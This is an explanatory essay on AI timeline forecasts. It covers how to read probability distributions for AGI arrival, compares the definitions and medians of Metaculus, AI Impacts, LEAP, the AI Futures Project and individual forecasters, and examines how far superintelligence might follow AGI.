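# AGI around 2030 to 2040, superintelligence around 2050: the forecasts, and whether they err on the slow side

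## The claim and how to read a forecast date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, specialist forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published many estimates of when each might arrive, which people in the field call "AI timelines". Each estimate depends on the exact test the forecaster chose for what counts as arrival.

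A common view is that AI is on course for AGI in the 2030s and superintelligence by about 2050, and that even these dates are probably too late. Those who hold it argue that people who forecast technology cannot allow for breakthroughs nobody has thought of yet. One example is a chip whose transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, consist of sheets a few atoms thick stacked in layers. Written out, the argument has five steps:

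1. Forecasting communities put AGI around 2030 to 2040 and superintelligence around 2050.
2. Measured progress in AI fits those dates.
3. Forecasts of technology usually prove too slow.
4. One reason is that they leave out breakthroughs nobody foresaw, such as stacked transistors a few atoms thick.
5. So AGI and superintelligence will probably arrive before the forecast dates.

What forecasters have published is a fact anyone can check. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. How past technology forecasts turned out is also a factual question, although the answer may depend on which forecasts are counted. The claim about measured progress combines fact and inference. Test scores are facts, but whether they "fit" AGI in the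 2030s depends on how much more progress AGI requires, which nobody has measured. The claim about breakthroughs also combines the two. Engineers can establish what a laboratory has built, but the idea that past forecasts were slow because they left out breakthroughs is a causal explanation.

The conclusion is an inference that could be wrong even if everything before it is true. It assumes that AGI forecasts resemble the technology forecasts that proved too slow, that AGI forecasters have not already corrected for this tendency, and that unforeseen breakthroughs outweigh unforeseen obstacles. Some forecasters lean the other way on the last point. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, reported in summer 2026 that its forecaster Eli Lifland described pushing one forecast about a year later than the group's own model because of "unknown unknowns".

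If progress so far fits the forecast dates, that is evidence that the dates are about right, which is in some tension with expecting AGI earlier. Someone who holds both views must think either that progress will later outpace the forecasts or that forecasters overestimate how much more progress AGI requires.

### A forecast is a spread of years

To judge whether a forecast date is too late, a reader must first know what the date means. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution that gives a chance for each year in which the event might happen, plus a chance that it never does. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that forecasts of uncertain quantities should in general be probability distributions, and that a single number is useful only if the forecaster states which feature of the distribution it reports.

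The invented forecast below shows how much that choice matters.

| When AGI arrives | Chance in this period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 12% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 7% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| 2061–2100 | 6% | 96% |
| After 2100 or never | 4% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, here the end of 2032. The quartiles are the dates by which it reaches 25% and 75%, here during 2029 and at the end of 2040. Forecasters also quote an 80% interval, which runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, here from 2028 to 2060.

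The mode comes more than four years before the median because the distribution has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive as late as a century from now. The probability is concentrated in the first few years and then declines slowly. No single year after 2032 is especially likely, but together those years hold half of the probability. A forecaster could therefore say without contradiction that 2028 is the most likely year for AGI and that there is an 80% chance it will not have arrived by the end of 2028.

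The mean is a poor summary of a distribution with such tails. Tom Adamczewski found this when he reanalyzed a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some respondents had given the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people had entered enormous numbers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski advised against reducing a survey to a single year, even the median, and recommended giving two points of the distribution, such as the dates for 20% and 80%.

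Surveys use another kind of median, taken across people. "The median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048" means that half of the experts give more and half give less. It doesn't show how far apart they are. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance for that year. The wording of the question also matters, as respondents asked for the probability by a fixed year tended to give later forecasts than those asked when a fixed probability would be reached.

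"AGI around 2030 to 2040" is therefore ambiguous. It could describe the medians of several forecasters who disagree, or the middle of one forecaster's distribution. In the argument above it has to mean medians, because calling a forecast too late most naturally refers to its median. A median already gives a 50% chance that the event happens sooner, so calling it too late means that the real chance is higher than 50%.

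### The most likely year in *AI 2027*

The best-known confusion of mode and median concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction that it would arrive that year. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" at publication and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

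In April 2025, the median forecast for AGI was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, and 2031 for Lifland, a co-author, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Both used a demanding definition of AGI: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of 2027 partly reflects when the writing began. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the story's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median at that time, and that the median had moved later by publication.

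By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Several newspapers reported the change, and AI Futures Project objected that they had compared the old mode with other kinds of figures, including new medians. Comparing a 2027 mode with a 2030 median makes a shift of two or three years look larger than it was. The group also warned that readers mistake another figure for a median, the date its computer model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ a good deal from the median of many simulated runs.

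*Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) works through one of Kokotajlo's more recent distributions. The most likely year was 2028, but the distribution gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on existential risk, thinks most people hear a named year as a deadline and may complain that the forecaster was wrong once it passes. A reader commenting on the essay called choosing the most likely year "a bit disingenuous" for a public audience. Lifland replied that a mode is a fair choice for a scenario if it is not too far out in the distribution and the authors are open about it. That seems right about honest intent, but the note about medians came seven months after the title.

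Ord also suspects that people with short and long timelines disagree partly because they are describing different parts of similar distributions. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Someone with that forecast can truthfully say both that the world might change within a few years and that the change will probably take more than ten.

### Dates with an "if" attached

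Some published medians are conditional, which means they give the halfway date assuming something else is true. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, asked its panel how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance. The median year, assuming it happens, was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

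This forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the 50% figure applies only if the condition holds, and the condition has a probability of 0.8 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to rise to 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians of separate answers from many people, but removing the condition certainly moves the date later.

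Forecast dates also depend on assumptions about how the world behaves. AI Futures Project stated in its summer 2026 update that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down, for example. The team had previously been unclear about this, and some members had assumed the opposite of what others did. To estimate when AGI will actually appear, a reader has to allow for some delay.

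### Too slow, too fast, and what outcomes can show

Writers on this subject often call forecasts too pessimistic or too optimistic, by which they mean too slow or too fast. 80,000 Hours, for example, judged that AI researchers' estimates have historically been "too pessimistic" and company leaders' too optimistic. A forecast is too pessimistic if it gives a later date or less progress than what happens, and too optimistic if it does the opposite. The labels don't describe whether the result is good for people, and those who are optimistic about speed are often not optimistic about the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast that year's AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely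 bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

A forecast can miss without being biased. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, that alone would not prove that the maker of the invented table was too slow, because the table gave a 20% chance of arrival by then, and things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. *Probabilistic forecasting primer*, a 2011 blog post on climate forecasts, explains that one result cannot refute a single statement that something is "likely", because no result is improbable enough under it, but a large set of such statements can be tested together. One result can still count heavily against a forecast that made it nearly impossible, as an arrival in 2028 would if the forecaster had given it one chance in a thousand.

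If a forecaster's medians are sound, about half of the events should happen before their median dates. Testing this takes many events. If three of four independent events came early, that would be little evidence of bias, because an unbiased forecaster would see three or more come early about 31% of the time. If 15 or more of 20 came early, chance would be a poor explanation, because an unbiased forecaster would see that only about 2% of the time.

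Statisticians have a fuller version that uses the whole distribution. For each event, they look up the probability the forecaster gave of it happening by the date it actually happened. In the invented table, an arrival at the end of 2028 scores 20%, and one at the end of 2040 scores 75%. Over many events, a well-calibrated forecaster's scores spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Mostly low scores mean that events keep happening earlier than expected, so the forecasts are too slow, while mostly high scores mean they are too fast. Scores bunched at both ends mean the forecaster's ranges are too narrow. The review article *Forecasting* (2020) describes this test and cautions that with few events, the scores can look uneven even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

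Events in AI are less independent than they seem. Epoch AI noted that scores on different AI tests tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of capability. If scores on twenty tests all beat their forecasts in the same year, they may therefore count as only a few separate surprises.

The scoring method can also make unbiased forecasts look biased. Averaging the size of the errors in years makes sound forecasts look too fast, because the long right tail means that late arrivals miss the median by decades and early ones by a few years. Gneiting showed that a score can mislead badly when it doesn't match the statistic being forecast. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who knew the true process and reported its mean every day had a slightly worse average absolute error than one who always answered 0.05. Forecasting the median minimizes expected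 absolute error, and in that skewed process the median was less than half the mean.

Checking forecasts too soon makes them look too slow. If someone in 2020 gave many milestones a median date of 2040, the only ones reached by 2026 are those that came early, so a tally of them alone will always make the forecaster look too slow. A fair count includes the milestones still outstanding and compares how many have arrived with how many the forecast implied would arrive by now. AGI has no agreed arrival to count, so evidence that its forecast dates are too late has to come from earlier AI milestones and from other technologies.

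## When AGI is expected, and what forecasters mean by it

Published median forecasts for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range reflects disagreement about the future, but some of it arises because forecasters use different tests for AGI. Some tests cover only desk work, while others also require a robot that can build a model car. Some compare AI with ordinary people, and others with the best expert in every field. A few also limit what the AI may cost.

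### Two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a community median. It has two long-running questions about AGI. A user called Anthony posed the weaker one in January 2020, and Matthew Barnett posed the stronger one that August. In both, AGI arrives when someone publicly announces a single software system that can pass four tests.

For the weaker question, the system must chat in text well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest where judges tried to tell programs from people. It must score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. It must match the top quarter of test-takers on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone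 in under 100 hours of play.

The stronger question has a tougher conversation test. Manifold, a betting site that runs its own market on the same criteria, describes it as a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges can send text, images and audio files and are told to ask questions that would expose a machine. The system must also average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt. Finally, it must assemble a detailed model car from ordinary instructions when connected to a robot body.

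Forecasters have moved the median for the stronger question a long way in both directions. It fell from 2057 to 2031 within about a year in 2022 and 2023. In February 2025, Metaculus showed April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. By late October 2025 the median had moved later, to June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. By July 2026 it had moved earlier again, to November 2030. In November 2026, the page for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* gave 15 April 2030. This is the same month as in the February 2025 forecast, but it is now less than three and a half years away instead of five.

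Metaculus's median for the weaker question has hardly moved. It was October 2027 in late October 2025 and 3 September 2027 in July 2026, when the quartiles were September 2026 and November 2029. Over the same period, the gap between this median and the one for the question with harder tests shrank from more than five and a half years to about three.

An AI able to pass the required tests could exist for a while before either question resolves. A system counts only once someone demonstrates that it can pass or its developers credibly state that it could, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do either for a test such as a forty-year-old video game.

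### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The surveys used two definitions that sound almost alike. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that "can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include physical work and concern what is feasible, whether or not businesses have adopted the machines.

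Researchers expect full automation of labor much later than HLMI. In the first three surveys, the median forecasts for HLMI were 2061, 2060 and 2047. For full automation of labor they were 2138, 2164 and 2116, according to the list in a Manifold question about the next survey. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, so full automation of labor should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

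In 2023 the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations was 69 years, and the wording alone seems to have produced it. AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, according to the *FAQ* on its methods, so the two groups should be similar. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of the job that seems hardest to automate. Researchers whose answers shift by decades with the wording probably don't have a firm date in mind.

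AI Impacts also asks the question in two forms. Some respondents always give the probability that the milestone will be feasible by a certain year ("fixed years"), while the others always give the year by which it will have, say, a 50% chance of being feasible ("fixed probabilities"). The fixed-years form tends to produce later forecasts, and the headline medians combine both forms.

The most quoted date from the 2023 survey, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, is based only on answers to the HLMI question and excludes those from experts asked about full automation of labor. Adamczewski treated the two questions as attempts to ask about the same thing and merged the answers. In his reanalysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also changed other parts of the method, so the merger doesn't explain the whole difference.

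Expert surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 authors to take its survey, and 2,778 of them, roughly 15%, took part. The group did find one imbalance, but it made the median forecast later, not earlier. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI earlier, and they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

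A bigger problem with the 2023 figures is that they are three years old. In the fourteen months between the 2022 survey and the October 2023 survey, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation.

### LEAP and the 90th-percentile professional

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the repeated survey behind the conditional forecast discussed in the previous section. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The organizers also survey members of the public and superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. For the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

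- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise if people improve.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The definition leaves out robotics, which makes it easier to meet than HLMI or the stronger Metaculus question. It is harder to meet in another way, because a system that outperformed nine out of ten accountants, translators and engineers would still fail if it could not outperform as many architects.

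The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely.

Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks most of the panel won't agree until 2043, should answer 2043. This wording lets the question be resolved without an impartial judge, but it mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel's opinion.

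Readers have misread similar wording before. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of the panel would say that a "rapid" progress scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the institute's report first presented such answers as the probability that a scenario would happen. But someone could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say it has. According to reader comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report after a blogger known as titotal pointed out the error.

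The experts on this panel expect AI to have large effects even though they expect AGI to arrive late. On average, they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at least as a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. They can hold both views because AI could transform the economy long before it beats strong professionals in every desk job.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

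The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts several steps on the way to AGI. It describes the first two as choices an AI company might face:

- An **automated coder** exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.
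- A **top-expert-dominating AI** matches or beats the leading human experts in virtually all kinds of cognitive work. This is the group's definition of AGI.

No company is likely to actually face either choice, so outsiders would have to infer what it would prefer. These tests have the advantage of concerning useful work, which exam scores may not capture.

The group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after the group corrected its old model, and to 2035 in November, as results came in from a new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

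By April 2026 the group's forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

Faster growth in AI's coding ability explains part of that change, but Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how much ability the milestone requires. The group estimated this with time horizons, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. He lowered this to one year after seeing what the model Claude Opus 4.6 could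 do.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less confident in forecasting from time horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they began to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The next change, on 10 November, was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who has the earliest dates in the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They revised their dates mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The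 new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

### Four individual forecasts

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, so it need not match experts. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

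Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder and its chief executive, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer".

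In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He used to expect a longer wait, but changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, remains less convinced. Two weeks later, in the debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI that improves AI will lead to systems better than any human expert.

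### The dates side by side

The table puts the earliest dates first. Hassabis and Patel each said when they expect AGI but did not call the date a median. The HLMI forecast for 2030 comes from the 421 people, described in the previous section, who predicted AI progress in 2025.

| Who | When asked | What has to happen | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
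| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | Chat, common sense, SAT mathematics, video game | September 2027 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI: what people can typically do | Before 2028 (65% chance) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
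| Metaculus, stronger question | November 2026 | Two-hour Turing test, exams, programming, robotics | April 2030 |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Best experts matched in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile professional in every desk job | 2047, if before 2100 |
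| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |

### How today's AI measures up

AI in December 2026 is very good at some things and unreliable at others that look easier. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The volunteers who maintain Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The same month, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that when staff gave its AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the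 code that serves models to users.

HLMI is the easiest definition to rule out. It requires AI to do every task unaided and better than people, so OpenAI's failed research tasks are enough to show that AI has not reached it. Even the Riemann proof would not fully count as unaided, since Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. One failure is also enough to rule out full automation of labor, because its definition covers "any" occupation. Both definitions include physical jobs.

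The exams in the Metaculus questions stopped being the obstacle some time ago. The hardest requirement in the stronger question is probably assembling the model car, because a system that can prove theorems may still be unable to control robotic hands. The weaker question doesn't require a robot, and its remaining hurdles are the conversation contest and the video game. An AI that could pass may go uncounted for some time because nobody has tested it or vouched for it.

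The most direct evidence for LEAP's definition comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). Experienced workers judged what AI models produced on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalog of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed on most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

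That projection uses a lower standard than LEAP's, though the figure sounds close to LEAP's 90%. Mertens and colleagues counted work of "minimally sufficient" quality as a success, and they tested only tasks that a language model could attempt. LEAP requires AI to beat a professional who is better than nine-tenths of the profession, in every occupation. Mertens and colleagues' latest data are more than a year old, so current models are probably better than these figures suggest, but AI still falls short on both quality and the range of occupations. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle, at least for some skilled work. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI chooses and plans experiments, the best model cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts.

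The leading AI companies do not yet have an automated coder, because they still need engineers to decide much of what the AI should write and to deal with what it gets wrong. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects evidence that they have come close to handing over the execution of research work to AI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labor.

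The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how far AI is from being an automated coder. According to the version of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) posted for discussion, surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that AI made them 4 times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Kokotajlo estimated that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20 times. The group acknowledges that employees probably overstate the benefit, which would mean AI is further from the milestone than the surveys suggest.

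*TasteVal* is the most directly relevant to the superhuman AI researcher. It measures judgment about experiments as an equivalent gain in computing power. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the human experts' baseline, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks gave quick feedback and had answers that were easy to check. Those conditions suit AI, but much real research lacks them. A company that had dismissed its researchers would also need its AI to do the routine engineering that OpenAI's agents still often fail at.

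AI may already meet the standard for top-expert-dominating AI in parts of mathematics, but the definition requires "virtually all" cognitive tasks. Minimal AGI is probably closer. It requires an AI to have every mental ability that people normally have, so an AI could qualify despite failing OpenAI's research tasks, which most people couldn't complete either. For the same reason, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence of minimal AGI. The proof doesn't settle Hassabis's test either. That test requires an AI trained on the physics of 1911 to work out what kind of theory was missing, whereas Riemann had already stated the conjecture that Alpöge and Claude set out to prove.

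### How well "2030 to 2040" fits

At the start of 2026, "around 2030 to 2040" was a fair summary of what regular AI forecasters thought. Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030, Metaculus's was around 2033 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. By December it was a poor summary, because most of the recent dates from people who follow AI closely fell between 2027 and 2030, while the larger expert surveys gave dates close to 2050. In the table, only Erdil's date and three dates of 2030 fall within the range. Ord's median of 2038 for world-transforming AI is a rare forecast well inside it.

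So whether AGI will probably come earlier than forecast depends on which forecast is meant. Someone who expects it in 2029 expects it two decades earlier than the LEAP experts do, but later than several of the forecasters in the table.

Definitions account for a few years of the differences between forecasts by people who forecast AI regularly. Metaculus's forecasts for its two questions were about three years apart in July. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that beats experts at nearly everything may arrive a year or less after a superhuman AI researcher, because it expects the first such researcher to help build that AI quickly. The 69-year gap between researchers' forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor is an exception, and it reflects how the wording affected their answers more than any real difference between the two events.

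In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected top-expert-dominating AI around 2029 and 2033, while LEAP's experts expected their milestone around 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates were earlier even though its milestone requires AI to match the best experts, a higher standard than LEAP's 90th percentile. LEAP's cost limit, its requirement for a commercial product and its panel vote might delay its date by some years, and the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody slows development makes its dates earlier. It's hard to see how these differences could add up to 17 years or more, so most of the gap must come from disagreement between the forecasters.

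Forecasts clearly depend on who is asked. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047, while Epoch AI's forecasters put it in 2030. The two surveys were little more than a year apart, but researchers had been revising their dates quickly, which suggests that timing explains some of the 17-year gap. People who volunteer to predict AI benchmarks probably follow the field more closely than most conference authors, and they may also have volunteered because they expect fast progress.

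LEAP allows a cleaner comparison because it asked different groups the same question at the same time. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also gave the earlier date for AGI, but by only three years.

Forecasts also vary with the forecaster's employer. In late summer 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The university researchers were more skeptical that AI would improve itself explosively, and many of the earliest AGI dates depend on that idea. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased models and internal results, but their careers, and often their shares,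 benefit from high expectations. The dates alone can't show which matters more, though Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that company leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

Some of the spread would remain even if everyone used one definition and had the same information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (such as the Riemann hypothesis) by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. They disagreed this widely even though the milestone leaves less room for argument about what counts than almost any other in AI.

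Lifland and Erdil both know the field well and have debated the subject for years. Epoch AI traced a crucial part of their disagreement to how much can be learned from benchmarks. Two people can expect the same test scores next year and still disagree by a decade about when AGI will arrive, because one takes high scores to mean that AI can nearly do the job, while the other thinks the tests leave out most of it.

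## When superintelligence is expected, and how long it might follow AGI

Forecasts of AGI in the 2030s and superintelligence by about 2050 imply a gap of roughly 10 to 20 years. Answers to a well-known survey from 2012 and 2013 give a similar gap. Many people who now publish estimates expect a gap of a few years or less, because they think AI that can do AI research will speed up its own improvement. Others doubt that such AI could improve much without more chips, data and time.

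### What counts as superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

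Neither definition specifies how far ahead the machine has to be, but AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chess ratings illustrate the size of that lead. A typical grandmaster is rated around 2,500 and the best player about 2,850, so leading the best player by twice that 350-point gap would take a rating of about 3,550. The strongest chess programs are rated above 3,600, although their ratings come from games between programs and aren't strictly comparable with human ratings.

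Chess programs have therefore been about that far ahead at chess for years, but a program that only plays chess is not a superintelligence, because the definition requires that lead in nearly every field at once. An AI that outclassed every mathematician but could not plan a clinical trial would not qualify either.

Superintelligence differs from AGI in degree, and the size of the difference depends on how AGI is defined. AGI as the AI Futures Project defines it already matches top experts at virtually everything, so it would only have to pull further ahead of them. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to think as well as people typically do, so it would first have to reach the level of top experts. Two forecasters who expect the same systems at the same times could therefore report gaps between AGI and superintelligence that differ by years.

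### Where 2050 comes from

Some futurists gave similar dates long ago. In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2040 and machines far beyond people by 2050, according to AI Futures Project. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and later chose 2045 for the "singularity", the point when he expected machine intelligence to vastly exceed that of all humanity combined. Moravec's two dates are 10 years apart and Kurzweil's are 16, though Kurzweil's singularity is a good deal more than the first superintelligence. Both forecasts relied heavily on the growth of computing power.

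Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the survey, contacting 549 people and getting 170 replies. They asked when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They called this high-level machine intelligence, but it is a much easier test than the one AI Impacts later used under the same name. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI passing Müller and Bostrom's test by 2040. They also asked how likely it was that AI would then go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

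The survey had no question about when superintelligence would arrive, so getting a date means combining other answers. The chance that superintelligence has followed AGI reaches 50% somewhere between 2 and 30 years after AGI. If the chance rises linearly between those points, it gets there after 19 years. If it rises quickly at first and then more slowly, 11 years is a fair estimate. Adding these gaps to 2040, the median date for AGI, gives 2051 to 2059. Adding medians is crude, but it produces both the popular date and the popular gap.

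The result depends heavily on who replied. The largest group, 72 of the 170, had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, and their median answer was a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The 29 who answered gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI and only a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that, which points to about 2080. Müller and Bostrom wanted to gauge perceptions and did not present the results as well-founded predictions.

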